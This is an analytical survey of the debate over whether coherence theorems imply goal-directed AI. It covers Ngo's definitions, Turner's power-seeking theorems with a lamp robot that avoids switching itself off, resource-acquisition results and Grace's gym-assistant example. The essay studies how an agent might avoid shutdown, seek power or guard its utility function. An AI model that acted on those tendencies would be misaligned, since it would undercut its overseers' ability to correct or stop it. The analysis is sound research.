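Ngo tested both definitions on a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Under the state definition, this is incoherent as long as the traveller could have stayed put. Under the history definition, the traveller may prefer universes in which it makes this trip. Any behaviour can be explained this way, so the history definition can't support a prediction that advanced agents will look coherent. Yudkowsky used this kind of trip as an example of incoherence, and Ngo inferred that he must have had states in mind. But no coherence theorem requires utility to be defined over states.

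The state definition also excludes preferences that seem sensible. Ngo's example is an author who wants to write a book so timeless that someone reads it every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether the author succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have vanished or been falsified. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thought that people who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously also care about histories more than states, and that almost everyone does this to some extent. He also cited Eric Drexler's proposal to replace a single general agent with many AI services, each with limits on the time and resources it may use. Whether a service kept to its time limit depends on its history, because a snapshot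 doesn't show how long a job took.

One can object that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, so the exact present state of the universe contains all the information about its past. Ngo didn't think expectations about AI should depend on such low-level physics. Even if the objection holds, it doesn't help the state definition, because utility functions over states are then as flexible as utility functions over histories.

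His next problem is that the traveller never really gets back to where it started, because it is now older and remembers the trip. Similarly, when the fruit trader gets a second apple, it remembers having had two other fruits. As with Dreier's pears on different days, the options are never quite the same, so even if outcomes are world states, no series of choices proves an inconsistency. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call it a change of mind or an inconsistency, although the person now remembers refusing the first offer. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory, or about the pattern of static on a television. Sometimes an agent should care about what it remembers, since exploring can give it information worth more than the fare.

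The trader's tastes might also have changed between trades, and Ngo noted that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function. He thought this mattered little for very capable agents, because they would protect their utility functions. A commenter argued that the problem could also be set aside because an agent that foresees a change can agree with its future self on a merged utility function that is better for both.

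Ngo later rewrote the Alignment Forum version of the post and added two difficulties. First, an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything and still be coherent, so one has to exclude agents with too much indifference. Another commenter pointed out that exact ties are extremely rare among possible reward functions, which makes this exclusion less arbitrary, though Ngo's other problems remain. Second, a real agent acts on uncertain beliefs, and any finite run of actions can be justified by some strange prior belief. One must therefore require a "reasonable" prior, and nobody agrees on what that means.

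With all its qualifications, Ngo's version of the claim was that advanced agents will look coherent with respect to outcomes that humans have sorted by the features they find important, leaving out goals that extend over time and assuming reasonable beliefs and limited indifference. He thought the claim now had so many vague terms that the standard theorems no longer supported it. He recommended giving up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and instead using Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

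Ngo added a note on his blog that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, but that he still stood by the post's overall argument. His doubt barely weakens his main objection. Anyone who calls the traveller incoherent has to decide which differences between two moments in San Francisco count, and the theorems don't determine which ones do.

### Resources as an input

A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) thought that critics who talked about the VNM theorem, which the essay never mentions, were discussing the wrong mathematics. The reviewer had in mind results such as the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem, and took them to show, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer, under some set of probabilities, or throws away resources.

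To apply such a theorem, we must decide what counts as a resource, such as money. We then infer the agent's preferences from what it spends, as Yudkowsky did. If it could have reached the same outcome with fewer resources, however its uncertainties turned out, it has wasted resources and is not maximizing expected utility. The fruit trader fails this test because it could have had its apple without paying.

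In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, the resources are the fruit itself. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she had not traded. Yudkowsky wrote that this is a mistake if apples have "any positive value to her at all". If she values trading for its own sake, or wants to be rid of apples, she has lost nothing.

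The resource, like the hospital's money, need not be something the agent wants for its own sake. The reviewer also thought the theorems could be useful far outside economics. A living cell has to use energy and scarce molecules efficiently, so the theorems should make definite predictions about a bacterium swimming in search of food. Unlike a claim that fits every possible behaviour, those predictions could be wrong, and an error would tell us something about bacteria or natural selection.

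The reviewer therefore called the statement that all behaviour maximizes expected utility "wildly misleading", because every system counts as a maximizer only if outcomes are defined trivially, for example as complete histories. Under a sensible definition, only some systems qualify.

Shah accepted most of this. The theorems do imply something about an agent's behaviour if we specify some resources and assume that the agent has no preferences about how it uses them but does have preferences about other things they can affect. But these are assumptions about the agent, and Shah was criticizing an argument that assumes only that the AI is intelligent. He thought that Yudkowsky's 2016 lecture relied on the resources assumption without defending or acknowledging it, and that this had led people, including himself, to believe that AI risk followed from a few axioms that are hard to dispute. He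 agreed that for any particular system it will often be obvious what the resources are.

The reviewer defended the assumption by arguing that agents with a significant effect on the world will generally treat some things as resources, because resources help with most goals. The reviewer added that the theorems don't show this and that establishing it takes some difficult steps. But one of the conclusions people had hoped to reach through coherence was that capable agents tend to seek resources. If that tendency is also the reason for thinking that coherence has content, much of the argument for danger is made before any theorem is used.

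The same reviewer had told Shah that his construction works less well when we know an agent's counterfactual behaviour. The fruit trader shows why. Suppose we let it choose between whole courses, two at a time: keep the apple and the dollar, make one trade and stop with a cherry and 99 cents, or go all the way round. If it picks the full circle over keeping the apple, keeping the apple over the single trade, and the single trade over the full circle, no ranking of histories fits its choices. We can't learn this by watching the trader once, since we see only the course it took. But the conclusion holds only if the full circle counts as the same outcome whichever alternative we offer with it. If the agent cares about what it turned down, a ranking can still fit its choices, much as one could for the person in the Allais paradox.

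Shah conceded the point but asked how anyone could know such choices when arguing about a machine that doesn't exist yet. We can't infer its choices between fruit just from knowing that it is intelligent. The reviewer called this a fair answer and thought they basically agreed, but still worried that Shah's post had left many readers thinking that useful applications of coherence arguments are much rarer than they are.

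### Limiting what utility may depend on

Other participants tried to keep the general argument by restricting the utility function. One of them observed that caring about states amounts to grouping histories and giving every history in a group the same utility. The other proposals also group histories in some way, and the choice of groups is hard to justify.

The simplest proposal is to leave the agent's actions out of the utility function. A commenter on Shah's post described a model with a sharp boundary between agent and environment, in which utility depends only on the state of the environment and the environment keeps no record of what the agent did. Shah's formula needs actions, so it can't be written in this model. Two patterns of twitching that leave the room in the same condition must have equal utility, so the robot's actual pattern can't be the unique best. It can still be one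 of many equally good patterns, so Ngo's rule against too much indifference is necessary here as well. Real environments also keep traces of actions, such as a warm motor. The commenter knew this and considered it beside the point, but the model is then an idealization, and anyone who relies on it has to explain why an AI's preferences would match it.

Shah asked what that reason would be. He could think of some, for example that people will want agents that pursue goals, or that training systems on our tasks will produce a general ability to pursue goals. But someone who accepts a reason like this has already accepted that the AI will be goal-directed, and doesn't need the theorem.

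The commenter who had written the circular utility function suggested letting utility depend on time, but only linearly. An agent could not then prefer a minute with an apple to a minute with a banana, but an hour with a banana to an hour with an apple. The fruit trader would stop going in circles, because if each fruit has a fixed value per minute, keeping the most valuable one is better than paying to rotate. The commenter thought that such functions would capture everything we care about. Ngo's author is a counterexample. If each year with a reader adds the same amount, a book that goes unread for one year in a thousand achieves 99.9 per cent of the goal, but the author would say that it had failed.

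In a later discussion on LessWrong, a participant proposed a more flexible approach, which slides a window along the history of the world, scores what is visible at each position, and adds up the scores. A window one step wide gives the ordinary reward function of reinforcement learning. Wider windows make it possible to score things that take time, such as the musician's song, which needs a few minutes, or the book, which needs a thousand years. A window as long as the universe's history gives utility over whole histories, which rules out no behavior. The width of the window therefore determines how much the theory rules out, and choosing it is a decision about what agents are likely to want.

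Another commenter, replying to Ngo, tied the choice of outcomes to Yudkowsky's argument that strong optimization removes wasteful behaviour. Waste here means a loss by the standards of the optimizing process, so we should treat two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish them. Suppose an agent twitches in a random sequence. No process is likely to distinguish that exact sequence from another, so both belong to the same outcome, and no utility function singles out the histories in which the agent twitched as it did. This restores content to the coherence argument in a principled way and fits what Yudkowsky wrote better than the other repairs do, but it requires us to know which differences matter to optimizers in our world. Ngo answered that anyone arguing from empirical facts about which goals to expect gains little by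 appealing to coherence.

Shah doubted that the argument would work even if outcomes were world states, "unless you have very coarse world states" that include only the features humans care about. Ngo's sunburned traveller shows why. If states are described in full detail, each occurs only once, and an agent can value each one however it likes. To call the fruit trader incoherent, we have to ignore the time of day and the trader's memories and count only the fruit and the money. That is reasonable for a human shopper, but for an AI whose preferences might be very unlike ours, it is a substantive guess about what the AI cares about.

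At least one argument supports the guess. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested that the more distant an agent's goal is, and the more its actions are only means to that goal, the less we should expect it to care about the path. For example, an agent that wants a bridge standing in fifty years has little reason to prefer one order of deliveries to another for its own sake. Ngo accepted this but replied that it would hold equally if the states were extended in time. The argument also assumes an agent with a distant goal.

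One reply to the LessWrong writer with the hungry diner avoids choosing a set of outcomes. On this view, "prefers A to B" describes how an agent deliberates, not what it would pay for in a given situation. An agent with circular preferences starts with A, notices that C is better, then that B is better than C, then that A is better than B, and never decides. It loses time to think, and unlike the diner, it can't claim to enjoy the circle, because it never gets to eat anything. The argument works whether the options are fruits or whole histories, provided that the agent decides by comparing them and has a better use for its time. It doesn't apply to a random number generator wired to a motor, which compares nothing, and it doesn't restrict what an agent that deliberates well may want.

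The choice affects which safety proposals researchers can rule out. In the discussion under Ngo's post, Shah explained what he saw as the main use of the claim that any superintelligent agent will maximize expected utility. If mathematics fixes everything else about the agent, the only way to influence it is through its utility function, so researchers can discard any safety proposal that doesn't do so. With utility over whole histories, this excludes no proposal, because anything that changes the agent's behaviour changes the utility function that fits it. With coarse outcomes it could exclude many, but then someone has to show that the agent's preferences are that coarse. When the argument resumed in 2026, one critic of Shah gave a reason to think so that doesn't come from the theorems, which was that training would remove strong preferences over histories. A defender of Shah replied that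 one can also define coherence as skill at bringing about future outcomes, and that goal-directedness then follows, but only because the definition already includes it.

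## The agent with a randomly chosen utility function: arguments from simplicity and from counting

Shah's three examples show that an agent can maximize a utility function without pursuing a goal. Several people accepted this but replied that we are unlikely to encounter such an agent. Some argued from simplicity, saying that a machine with an arbitrary response to every situation would be too large to build. Others argued from counting, and tried to show that an agent maximizing a randomly chosen utility function would usually avoid shutdown and keep its options open. Neither reply contradicts Shah, since each adds a premise about which utility functions to expect.

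### A table larger than the universe

The co-author who had corrected Shah's formula also gave the simplicity argument. Under an effectively random policy, the action after one history is unrelated to the action after any other. No rule generates such a policy, so a machine can follow it only by looking up each action in a table, which the co-author thought would be larger than the physical universe.

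Suppose a very simple agent takes one of two actions at each step and then sees one of two things. After t steps there are 4ᵗ possible histories. A table covering the agent's first 134 choices needs 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4¹³³ entries, or about 1.6 × 10⁸⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If the table leaves out histories that the agent's own earlier choices rule out, it still passes that number at the 266th choice.

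Compression rarely saves much space either. A table with N binary entries takes N bits to write out, and there are 2ᴺ such tables. Fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

The co-author concluded that the AI systems people build won't be anywhere near this extreme, and that the argument from coherence to goal-directedness "basically goes through" once one considers computational complexity. The co-author also recalled Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that behaves as if it understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent seems harder to build than one that gets the sum right, and perhaps agents that are incoherent in an intuitive sense are harder to build too.

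Shah answered that "you could have the randomly twitching robot". A random number generator wired to motors doesn't need to store a table, because it produces each action when it is needed. The agent that always picks the action beginning with "A" needs only a line or two of code. The simplicity argument therefore excludes only one of Shah's three examples, the agent with a stored random policy. A machine without goals can also be simpler than one with them, as a rock is simpler than any chess program.

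On the analogy, Shah thought an AI's beliefs would probably be consistent wherever the corresponding human beliefs are, but that this is quite different from having a goal. He agreed with the co-author's broader point insofar as it concerned economic efficiency, which he had treated separately. The co-author wanted to make the stronger claim that real general intelligence requires goal-directed behaviour given the physical limits of the world. The co-author suspected that they really disagreed about how far a system can depart from goal-directedness before its performance suffers, a question the lookup-table calculation does not answer.

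### The shortest prediction

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez applied the simplicity requirement to our description of the agent instead of to the agent itself. He calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximizer.

He imagined sending someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. One candidate prints "twitch" over and over. Another contains a model of the whole world and uses it to find the twitch that scores highest on the utility function Shah built to fit the robot's behavior. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. Because the second kind of program must contain the utility function, it can be shorter only if that function is fairly simple. Vanessa Kosoy's formal measure of goal-directedness also penalizes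 complicated utility functions.

Fernandez also gave a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if modelling it as a maximizer is your best way of predicting it, given your limited time and computing power. For example, you could work out a chess program's next move by running its source code by hand, but it is usually better to ask what you would do if you wanted to win. This version depends on who is predicting, whereas the version about program length depends on the programming language, though changing the language alters the comparison by at most a constant.

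He expected most systems that are best modelled as maximizers, including maximizers of very odd utility functions, to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals. He imagined that his own goal was to bring about some extremely specific state of the world, of the kind the twitching robot happens to produce, described without mentioning the robot. He would then want computing power to predict the results of his actions, an accurate model of his surroundings, and some assurance that nobody would turn him off too early.

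Shah objected that the definition "proves too much" if one uses it to argue for danger. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if they had intentions, and this may be the best model for people without technical knowledge, but it doesn't follow that they should expect their laptops to take over the world. A commenter replied that a good definition should also count mice as goal-directed without implying that they are dangerous, and that danger increases with the optimization power of whatever model fits best.

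The laptop counts against only the looser version, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop would presumably describe its software rather than attribute wishes to it. But nobody can find the shortest predicting program for a machine that doesn't exist yet. Another commenter thought this made the definition unhelpful where it mattered most, because to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, one has to work out how it would behave, and by then one could check directly whether it would deceive us.

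Fernandez also believed that most systems more intelligent than us will be best modeled as maximizers or something close to them. This step would connect intelligence to goals, and he left it for another post. Shah considered the rest compatible with his own view, since he had wanted people to base their arguments on goal-directedness rather than on utility maximization.

### When extra resources help

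In the counting arguments, one starts with the utility functions and works out what an agent maximizing each of them would do. Some mathematical work on this question predates Shah's post. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares called Omohundro's arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to prove a version of them.

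Their theorem assumes that using additional resources lets the agent carry out a strategy with strictly higher utility than it could get without them. If so, every optimal strategy uses the additional resources. Suppose an agent can produce 10 units of something it values with the energy it has, and 15 if it also burns everything in a neighbouring region where people live. If it doesn't care what happens there, it burns the region. If it values leaving the region alone at 6, it gets 16 by doing so and 15 by burning it, so it leaves the region alone.

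A reader of Shah's post noticed that the twitching robot fails the paper's condition, because no amount of extra energy lets it reach a higher utility. The theorem therefore applies to agents for which resources are useful, not to Shah's example. The mathematician and AI safety researcher Alex Turner added that the conclusion about burning the region requires a utility function that is completely indifferent or hostile to the people in it. In his earlier *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, Turner was surprised that anyone had proved the idea even "within the confines of a reasonable toy model".

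The condition doesn't specify how many utility functions satisfy it. Turner's theorems were meant to show how many do, and they don't assume that anything is a resource.

### One end state against three

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied which choices are optimal for most reward functions in a given Markov decision process. Each reward function assigns a number to every state.

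Suppose a robot controls a lamp. It can switch itself off, which leaves the lamp dark for ever, or go into standby, which turns the lamp white. From standby it can turn the lamp red, green or blue, and the lamp then stays that colour. Switching off leads to one end state, while standby can lead to any of three. We don't know the robot's reward function, so we draw a reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution.

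If the robot is completely far-sighted, meaning that it cares only about its average reward over an endless future, then only the end states matter. Each of the four rewards, for dark, red, green and blue, is equally likely to be the highest. The robot switches itself off only if the reward for dark is the highest, so it stays on with probability 3/4.

A short-sighted robot behaves differently. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The robot stays on if

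(1 − γ) × white + γ × (the highest of red, green and blue) > dark

If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, white averages 1/2 and the highest of three rewards averages 3/4. The chance that dark is below a given number between 0 and 1 equals that number, so the robot stays on with probability (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. That probability is 1/2 for a robot that looks only one step ahead and approaches 3/4 as the robot becomes more far-sighted. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists the conditions that an early form of the result needed: an optimal, infinitely far-sighted agent, a finite and deterministic environment, and independent rewards from one continuous, bounded distribution.

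Turner and colleagues removed the need for a random draw by counting permutations. Suppose a reward function assigns 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the four end states. These numbers can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. A far-sighted robot switches itself off in the 6 where dark gets the 10, and stays on in the other 18. In the proof, whenever a reward function favours dark, swapping dark's reward with that of red, green or blue produces one that favours staying on. The same reasoning works for any starting reward function, so "most" here means most rearrangements of each reward function, with every rearrangement counting equally.

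The theorem applies when the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another. If going left in Pac-Man means running into a ghost, it leads to a single "game over" state, while going right keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions over the game's states favour going right, although hardly any resemble the usual score.

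Turner and colleagues also defined power as, roughly, the highest reward an agent can get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. For a very far-sighted robot with rewards between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 when the lamp is dark and 3/4 in standby. An agent seeks power by moving to states from which it could achieve many different goals, and a robot does so merely by staying switched on. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking takes power from anyone else.

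### What gets counted

The figure of 3/4 depends on treating the four lamp colours as the outcomes. To see this, suppose the robot presses a coloured button twice after going into standby, and the lamp changes colour each time. If the robot has switched itself off, it can still press the buttons, but nothing happens. We now assign independent random utilities to three kinds of outcome.

| Utility attaches to | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Chance that staying on is best |
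|---|---|---|---|
| The final colour | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The sequence of colours | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |
| The sequence of buttons pressed | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |

The robot and its surroundings are the same in every row. If utility is assigned to complete histories of actions, there are as many histories with the robot off as with it on. Each history is equally likely to be the best, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

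Turner (2021) reached the same three results with a larger example, in which an agent flips one pixel of a black-and-white image at each of 50 steps, and flipping a particular pixel at the first step kills the agent. With a four-pixel image, dying leads to one sequence of images and surviving leads to 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Survival is therefore optimal for nearly all utility functions over sequences of images. The tendency is much weaker if utility depends only on the final image, since there are at most sixteen possible final images. With utility over histories that include the agent's actions, Turner found no such tendency, and wrote that optimal behaviour would look like random twitching. Shah's formula uses histories of this kind, so drawing a utility function at random from those he had in mind gives the sort of agent he described.

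The last row of the table depends on whether a robot that is off still has actions, a modelling choice that the mathematics doesn't settle. The row assumes that the robot can still press buttons, as agents in the standard formal models always have actions available. If we assume instead that a robot that is off takes no actions, there is one history after switching off and nine after staying on, and the chance returns to 9/10.

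If the laws of physics are reversible and the agent sees everything, each sequence of actions leads to a different exact state of the world. Turner noted that having utility over states is then basically the same as having utility over action histories. Ngo had met the same difficulty when he tried to define coherence over states. The tendency to avoid shutdown depends on grouping together states that differ only in small traces of what the robot did, or on the agent being unable to see those traces.

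### Coherent preferences as evidence

In August 2021, Turner connected these counts to the VNM theorem. Suppose an agent prefers dark to red, red to green and green to blue, and has coherent preferences over lotteries between them. Swapping "dark" and "red" throughout gives another coherent set of preferences, in which red comes first. Turner proved that relabelling the outcomes in a preference ordering relabels the corresponding utility function in the same way. The proportion that favours staying on is therefore the same for preference orderings as for utility functions.

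He concluded that when his theorems apply, coherence is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. In the lamp example, a robot that chooses between off and standby by tossing a coin stays on half the time. If we learn that it has coherent preferences over the final colours, but know nothing about what they are, our estimate of the chance that it stays on rises to 3/4. If we learn only that it has coherent preferences over action histories, the estimate stays at 1/2.

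Another researcher on the Forum welcomed this as a formal substitute for the vague distinction between goal-directed and other agents, which had led to a partial stalemate. Shah and Turner still described the result differently. Shah said that coherence arguments are not enough without a further assumption, such as the one about resources that he had found in Yudkowsky's lecture. Turner replied that they are sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over, and that any coherence argument already specifies this. Shah thought they disagreed only about the word "assumption". Shah had a point, because "a superintelligent AI will have coherent preferences, so it will avoid shutdown" leaves out the fact that Turner's result depends on.

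### Utilities that nobody draws at random

No one chooses an AI's objective by drawing a random reward for each state of the world. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote about giving every rearrangement of rewards among states equal weight, and noted in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In a later post, Turner considered objectives such as scoring a touchdown or solving a Rubik's cube. Most rearrangements of these objectives follow no simple rule about which states get high reward, and practical ways of specifying objectives don't allow that much freedom.

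One possible fix is to give simple utility functions more weight, which would combine the two arguments in this section. A commenter asked Turner whether his results would still hold after such a change. Shah first thought that something similar would hold, because each rearranged function takes only slightly longer to describe than the original. Another commenter pointed out that specifying a particular rearrangement takes extra bits. If a function has a description of k bits, its weight is about 2⁻ᵏ. Specifying one of N rearrangements adds about log₂N bits, plus a constant c, so each rearranged function has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᶜ/N. Together, all N have a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᶜ, which is no more than that of the original function alone.

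The same commenter added that c is not small, because the description has to include the environment, which could easily take over 100 bits. In that case the guaranteed total would be less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight. Shah retracted his claim. The objection shows that this proof that simple utility functions mostly favour staying on fails, but not that they mostly favour switching off. For the lamp, "1 for red and 0 otherwise" and "1 for dark and 0 otherwise" are about equally simple, and three of the four functions of this form favour staying on.

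Chess programs provide some evidence that the counting effect is real when the values are random. A program normally looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. D. F. Beal and M. C. Smith tested programs that used random numbers as scores, and found that those that looked further ahead beat those that looked less far. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random number, so the deeper program tends to choose moves that leave it more moves later, which is usually an advantage in chess. The theorem relies on the same reasoning and the same assumption that nobody had any reason to assign one score rather than another.

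Turner later considered the theorems much less important. In May 2023 he added a note to his original post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how the post treated reward, and explained elsewhere that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that reward in training mostly serves to update a network. A system trained with a certain reward function need not end up wanting reward or choosing whatever maximizes it. His later work dropped the assumption that agents act optimally.

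Philosophers asked how much the counts would prove even if the random draw were a fair model. Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014 that convergent instrumental subgoals make catastrophe the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to test this for an agent whose intrinsic desires are random. It finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. It finds no bias towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list and concludes that these results only weakly support his prediction of catastrophe. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that theorems like those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner do not establish that an existential catastrophe from AI is more likely.

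Counting utility functions is useful mainly when we know nothing about how an agent got its own. The count can then show that wanting to stay on needs no special explanation, since three out of four arbitrary preferences over end states produce it in the lamp example. Any information about where the utilities come from replaces the count. For example, a designer who wants the lamp robot to switch itself off at night will deliberately give dark the highest reward, even though only one in four arbitrary preferences would do so.

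The count becomes relevant again if the designer makes a mistake unrelated to shutdown. A designer who thinks only about what colour the lamp should be in use may write "1 for red and 0 otherwise", and the robot will then stay on all night. Turner and colleagues were worried about something like this when they wrote that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether real errors in specifying or training an AI's aims are of this kind depends on how developers build the systems, which the theorems don't cover.

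## The gym membership: Grace's argument that coherence is a force toward goal-directedness

Counting utility functions is useful when we know nothing about how an agent got its wants. In March 2021 Katja Grace started instead with an agent that already has conflicting wants. She argued that the conflict makes the agent lose something it values, that this loss gives someone a reason to resolve the conflict, and that the agent will usually look more goal-directed afterwards. She presented this as her current view and said she hadn't read everything on the subject.

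### Entailment and probability

Grace's version of the argument Shah had attacked is more cautious than the one many readers remembered. She argued that advanced AI will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards, so it will become roughly coherent, until more coherence is no longer worthwhile. She also noted that an incoherent agent loses out only in certain situations, which may never arise.

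In Grace's reconstruction, Shah's counterargument is that any observed behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't predict what a creature will do from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. She added a step to show that the dispute wasn't just about the word "goal-directed". Not all behaviour threatens humanity, so a concept that fits every behaviour can't imply that AI is a threat.

Grace thought Shah's inference was mistaken. Shah's formula shows only that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, which Grace called "hardly saying anything". Coherence could still make some behaviour much more probable, just as weighting a die towards six makes a six more likely without making any other result impossible. The danger from AI depends on how probable the dangerous behaviour is.

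But one can restate Shah's point in terms of probability. If every behaviour B counts as coherent, then P(coherent | B) = 1 for every B, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(B | coherent) = P(coherent | B) × P(B) / P(coherent) = P(B)

because P(coherent) is also 1. Learning that a creature is coherent would then leave the odds exactly as they were. Grace anticipated this reply. In these terms, her answer is that P(coherent | B) isn't always 1, because whether a creature is coherent depends on what it wants and believes as well as on what it does.

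### Three decisions about a gym

Her main example is Assistant-Bot, which arranges a gym membership for its user in three steps.

| Decision | Weekly price | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a membership | $5 | The gym |
| Accepts an upgrade | $7 | The gym and morning classes |
| Accepts an "off-time" discount | $6 | The gym in the evenings only |

The user ends up paying a dollar a week more than at the start, or $52 a year. The upgrade was for morning classes, and someone who can use the gym only in the evenings can't attend them.

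An outside observer could still attribute preferences to Assistant-Bot that make all of this behavior coherent. It might want to perform exactly this sequence of actions, or it might like talking to the gym's sales bot or agreeing to things. Grace also suggested that it might prefer prices whose prime factors have a larger sum. That would explain the upgrade but not the discount, because the prime factors of 6 add up to only 5.

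Suppose, though, that Assistant-Bot wants its user to have a gym membership, a better one if possible, and more money, but weighs these wants differently from one decision to the next. Let c be the weekly value it places on the morning classes, and d the value it places on being able to use the gym outside the evenings for anything else. Accepting the upgrade makes sense only if c is more than $2, and accepting the discount makes sense only if c + d is less than $1. Both conditions can hold only if d is negative, meaning that Assistant-Bot would rather its user couldn't go in the daytime.

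Assistant-Bot prefers money to nothing, but its current way of deciding gives money away for nothing. Grace argued that this gives it a reason to change how it decides, and that if its decisions come from something like preferences, the natural change is to make those preferences more consistent. Coherence doesn't determine what the new preferences should be. If Assistant-Bot settles on valuing the classes at $3, it will take the upgrade, refuse the discount and pay $7. If it settles on 50 cents, it will refuse the upgrade. Either way, the user no longer pays extra for nothing.

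This makes coherence informative again, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all such assistants would take the $6 deal and half would keep the $5 membership. Suppose also that 10 per cent of those taking the deal have some odd taste that it satisfies, and so are coherent, while 90 per cent of those keeping the membership have consistent wants. If we learn that an assistant is coherent, the chance that it took the deal falls from 50 per cent to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10 per cent.

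Grace applied the same reasoning to a twitching creature she called Alex. Shah's formula gives a utility function that Alex maximizes. But if Alex has actual preferences that don't favour this exact series of twitches, and can notice and correct the problem, it will stop twitching in this way. Shah's twitching robot was a random number generator wired to motors, whereas Grace asked her readers to "suppose" that Alex has preferences and beliefs. Grace and Shah were therefore discussing different creatures, although this became clear only in the comments.

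### Two parked cars

Economists often define preferences by what an agent chooses. Under that definition, Assistant-Bot has no hidden wants that its choices could fail to satisfy. To show that internal preferences can be real, Grace asked readers to imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's plan.

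An observer sees two stationary cars but should expect them to behave differently. The contented couple will probably stay where they are, while the people in the other car may settle their disagreement and drive off. Grace thought that a single agent could also contain physical mechanisms whose conflict leads to change. People notice conflicts among their own preferences and try to resolve them, which she took as a sign that human preferences are more than a summary of human behaviour.

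The comparison works well for couples because each partner clearly wants something. It is less clear whether the parts of a machine want anything, and Grace left this partly open. She wondered whether "preferences" was the right word for something that doesn't rank outcomes, and considered rules such as "given X and Y, choose X", which imply nothing about a choice between X and Z. She also suggested that an incoherent creature might contain a table of actions for different situations, or noisy feelings about options combined with moral prohibitions. She tentatively proposed that something is a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this again defines preferences by behaviour.

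### Who would do the reforming

Grace pointed out that coherence arguments won't "fly in from the platonic realm" and change anybody. They describe incentives, to which someone or something has to respond, and she saw three ways for this to happen:

- the agent notices its own incoherence and fixes it;
- its designers, or a selection procedure that rewards success, make it more coherent;
- coherent agents do better than incoherent ones in competition.

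Grace mainly discussed self-reform. She expected the other routes to be similar, but said she hadn't thought them through.

Designers have a reason to correct an assistant even when it is perfectly coherent. Suppose an assistant values red balls at one price on Tuesdays and at another on Wednesdays. These preferences can be coherent, so the assistant faces no internal pressure to change them. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the assistant then pays $15 because it's Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. The owner therefore wants an assistant that agrees with the owner. AI Impacts later noted that it is unclear whether coherence adds anything to that motive, since the owner's corrections will make the assistant more coherent only to the extent that the owner's preferences are more coherent.

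Pressure to be coherent is stronger around other coherent agents. According to *Agency and Coherence*, lifeless matter presents traps at random, so an incoherent creature falls into one only by chance. Coherent agents, however, will look for incoherent ones to exploit. Developers mostly train machine-learning models alone, so these models should face some pressure to be coherent, but less than they would among rivals.

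A participant in the renewed debate of 2026 imagined a class of high-school students trading in a pretend stock market. The students don't care about making money and only want the ticker to show funny numbers such as 666, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another participant replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to coherent traders. This is true of a market, where a trader without money has to stop, but less clearly true of an AI system, which keeps running for as long as someone is willing to run it.

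Incoherence may also survive because there is an easier way to stop the losses. A commenter on Grace's post observed that a creature facing one particular money pump could install a "cheap hack" against it and leave its other preferences alone. Assistant-Bot could have adopted the rule "never accept a second offer from a gym", which would have saved it the dollar but not prevented the same mistake when buying a phone contract.

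### Red balls, company directors and a dolphin

An agent could also become more coherent without becoming more goal-directed, because the robot that maximizes utility by twitching is coherent. Grace called her answer a guess and offered four hypotheses about what usually happens when something makes an agent more coherent.

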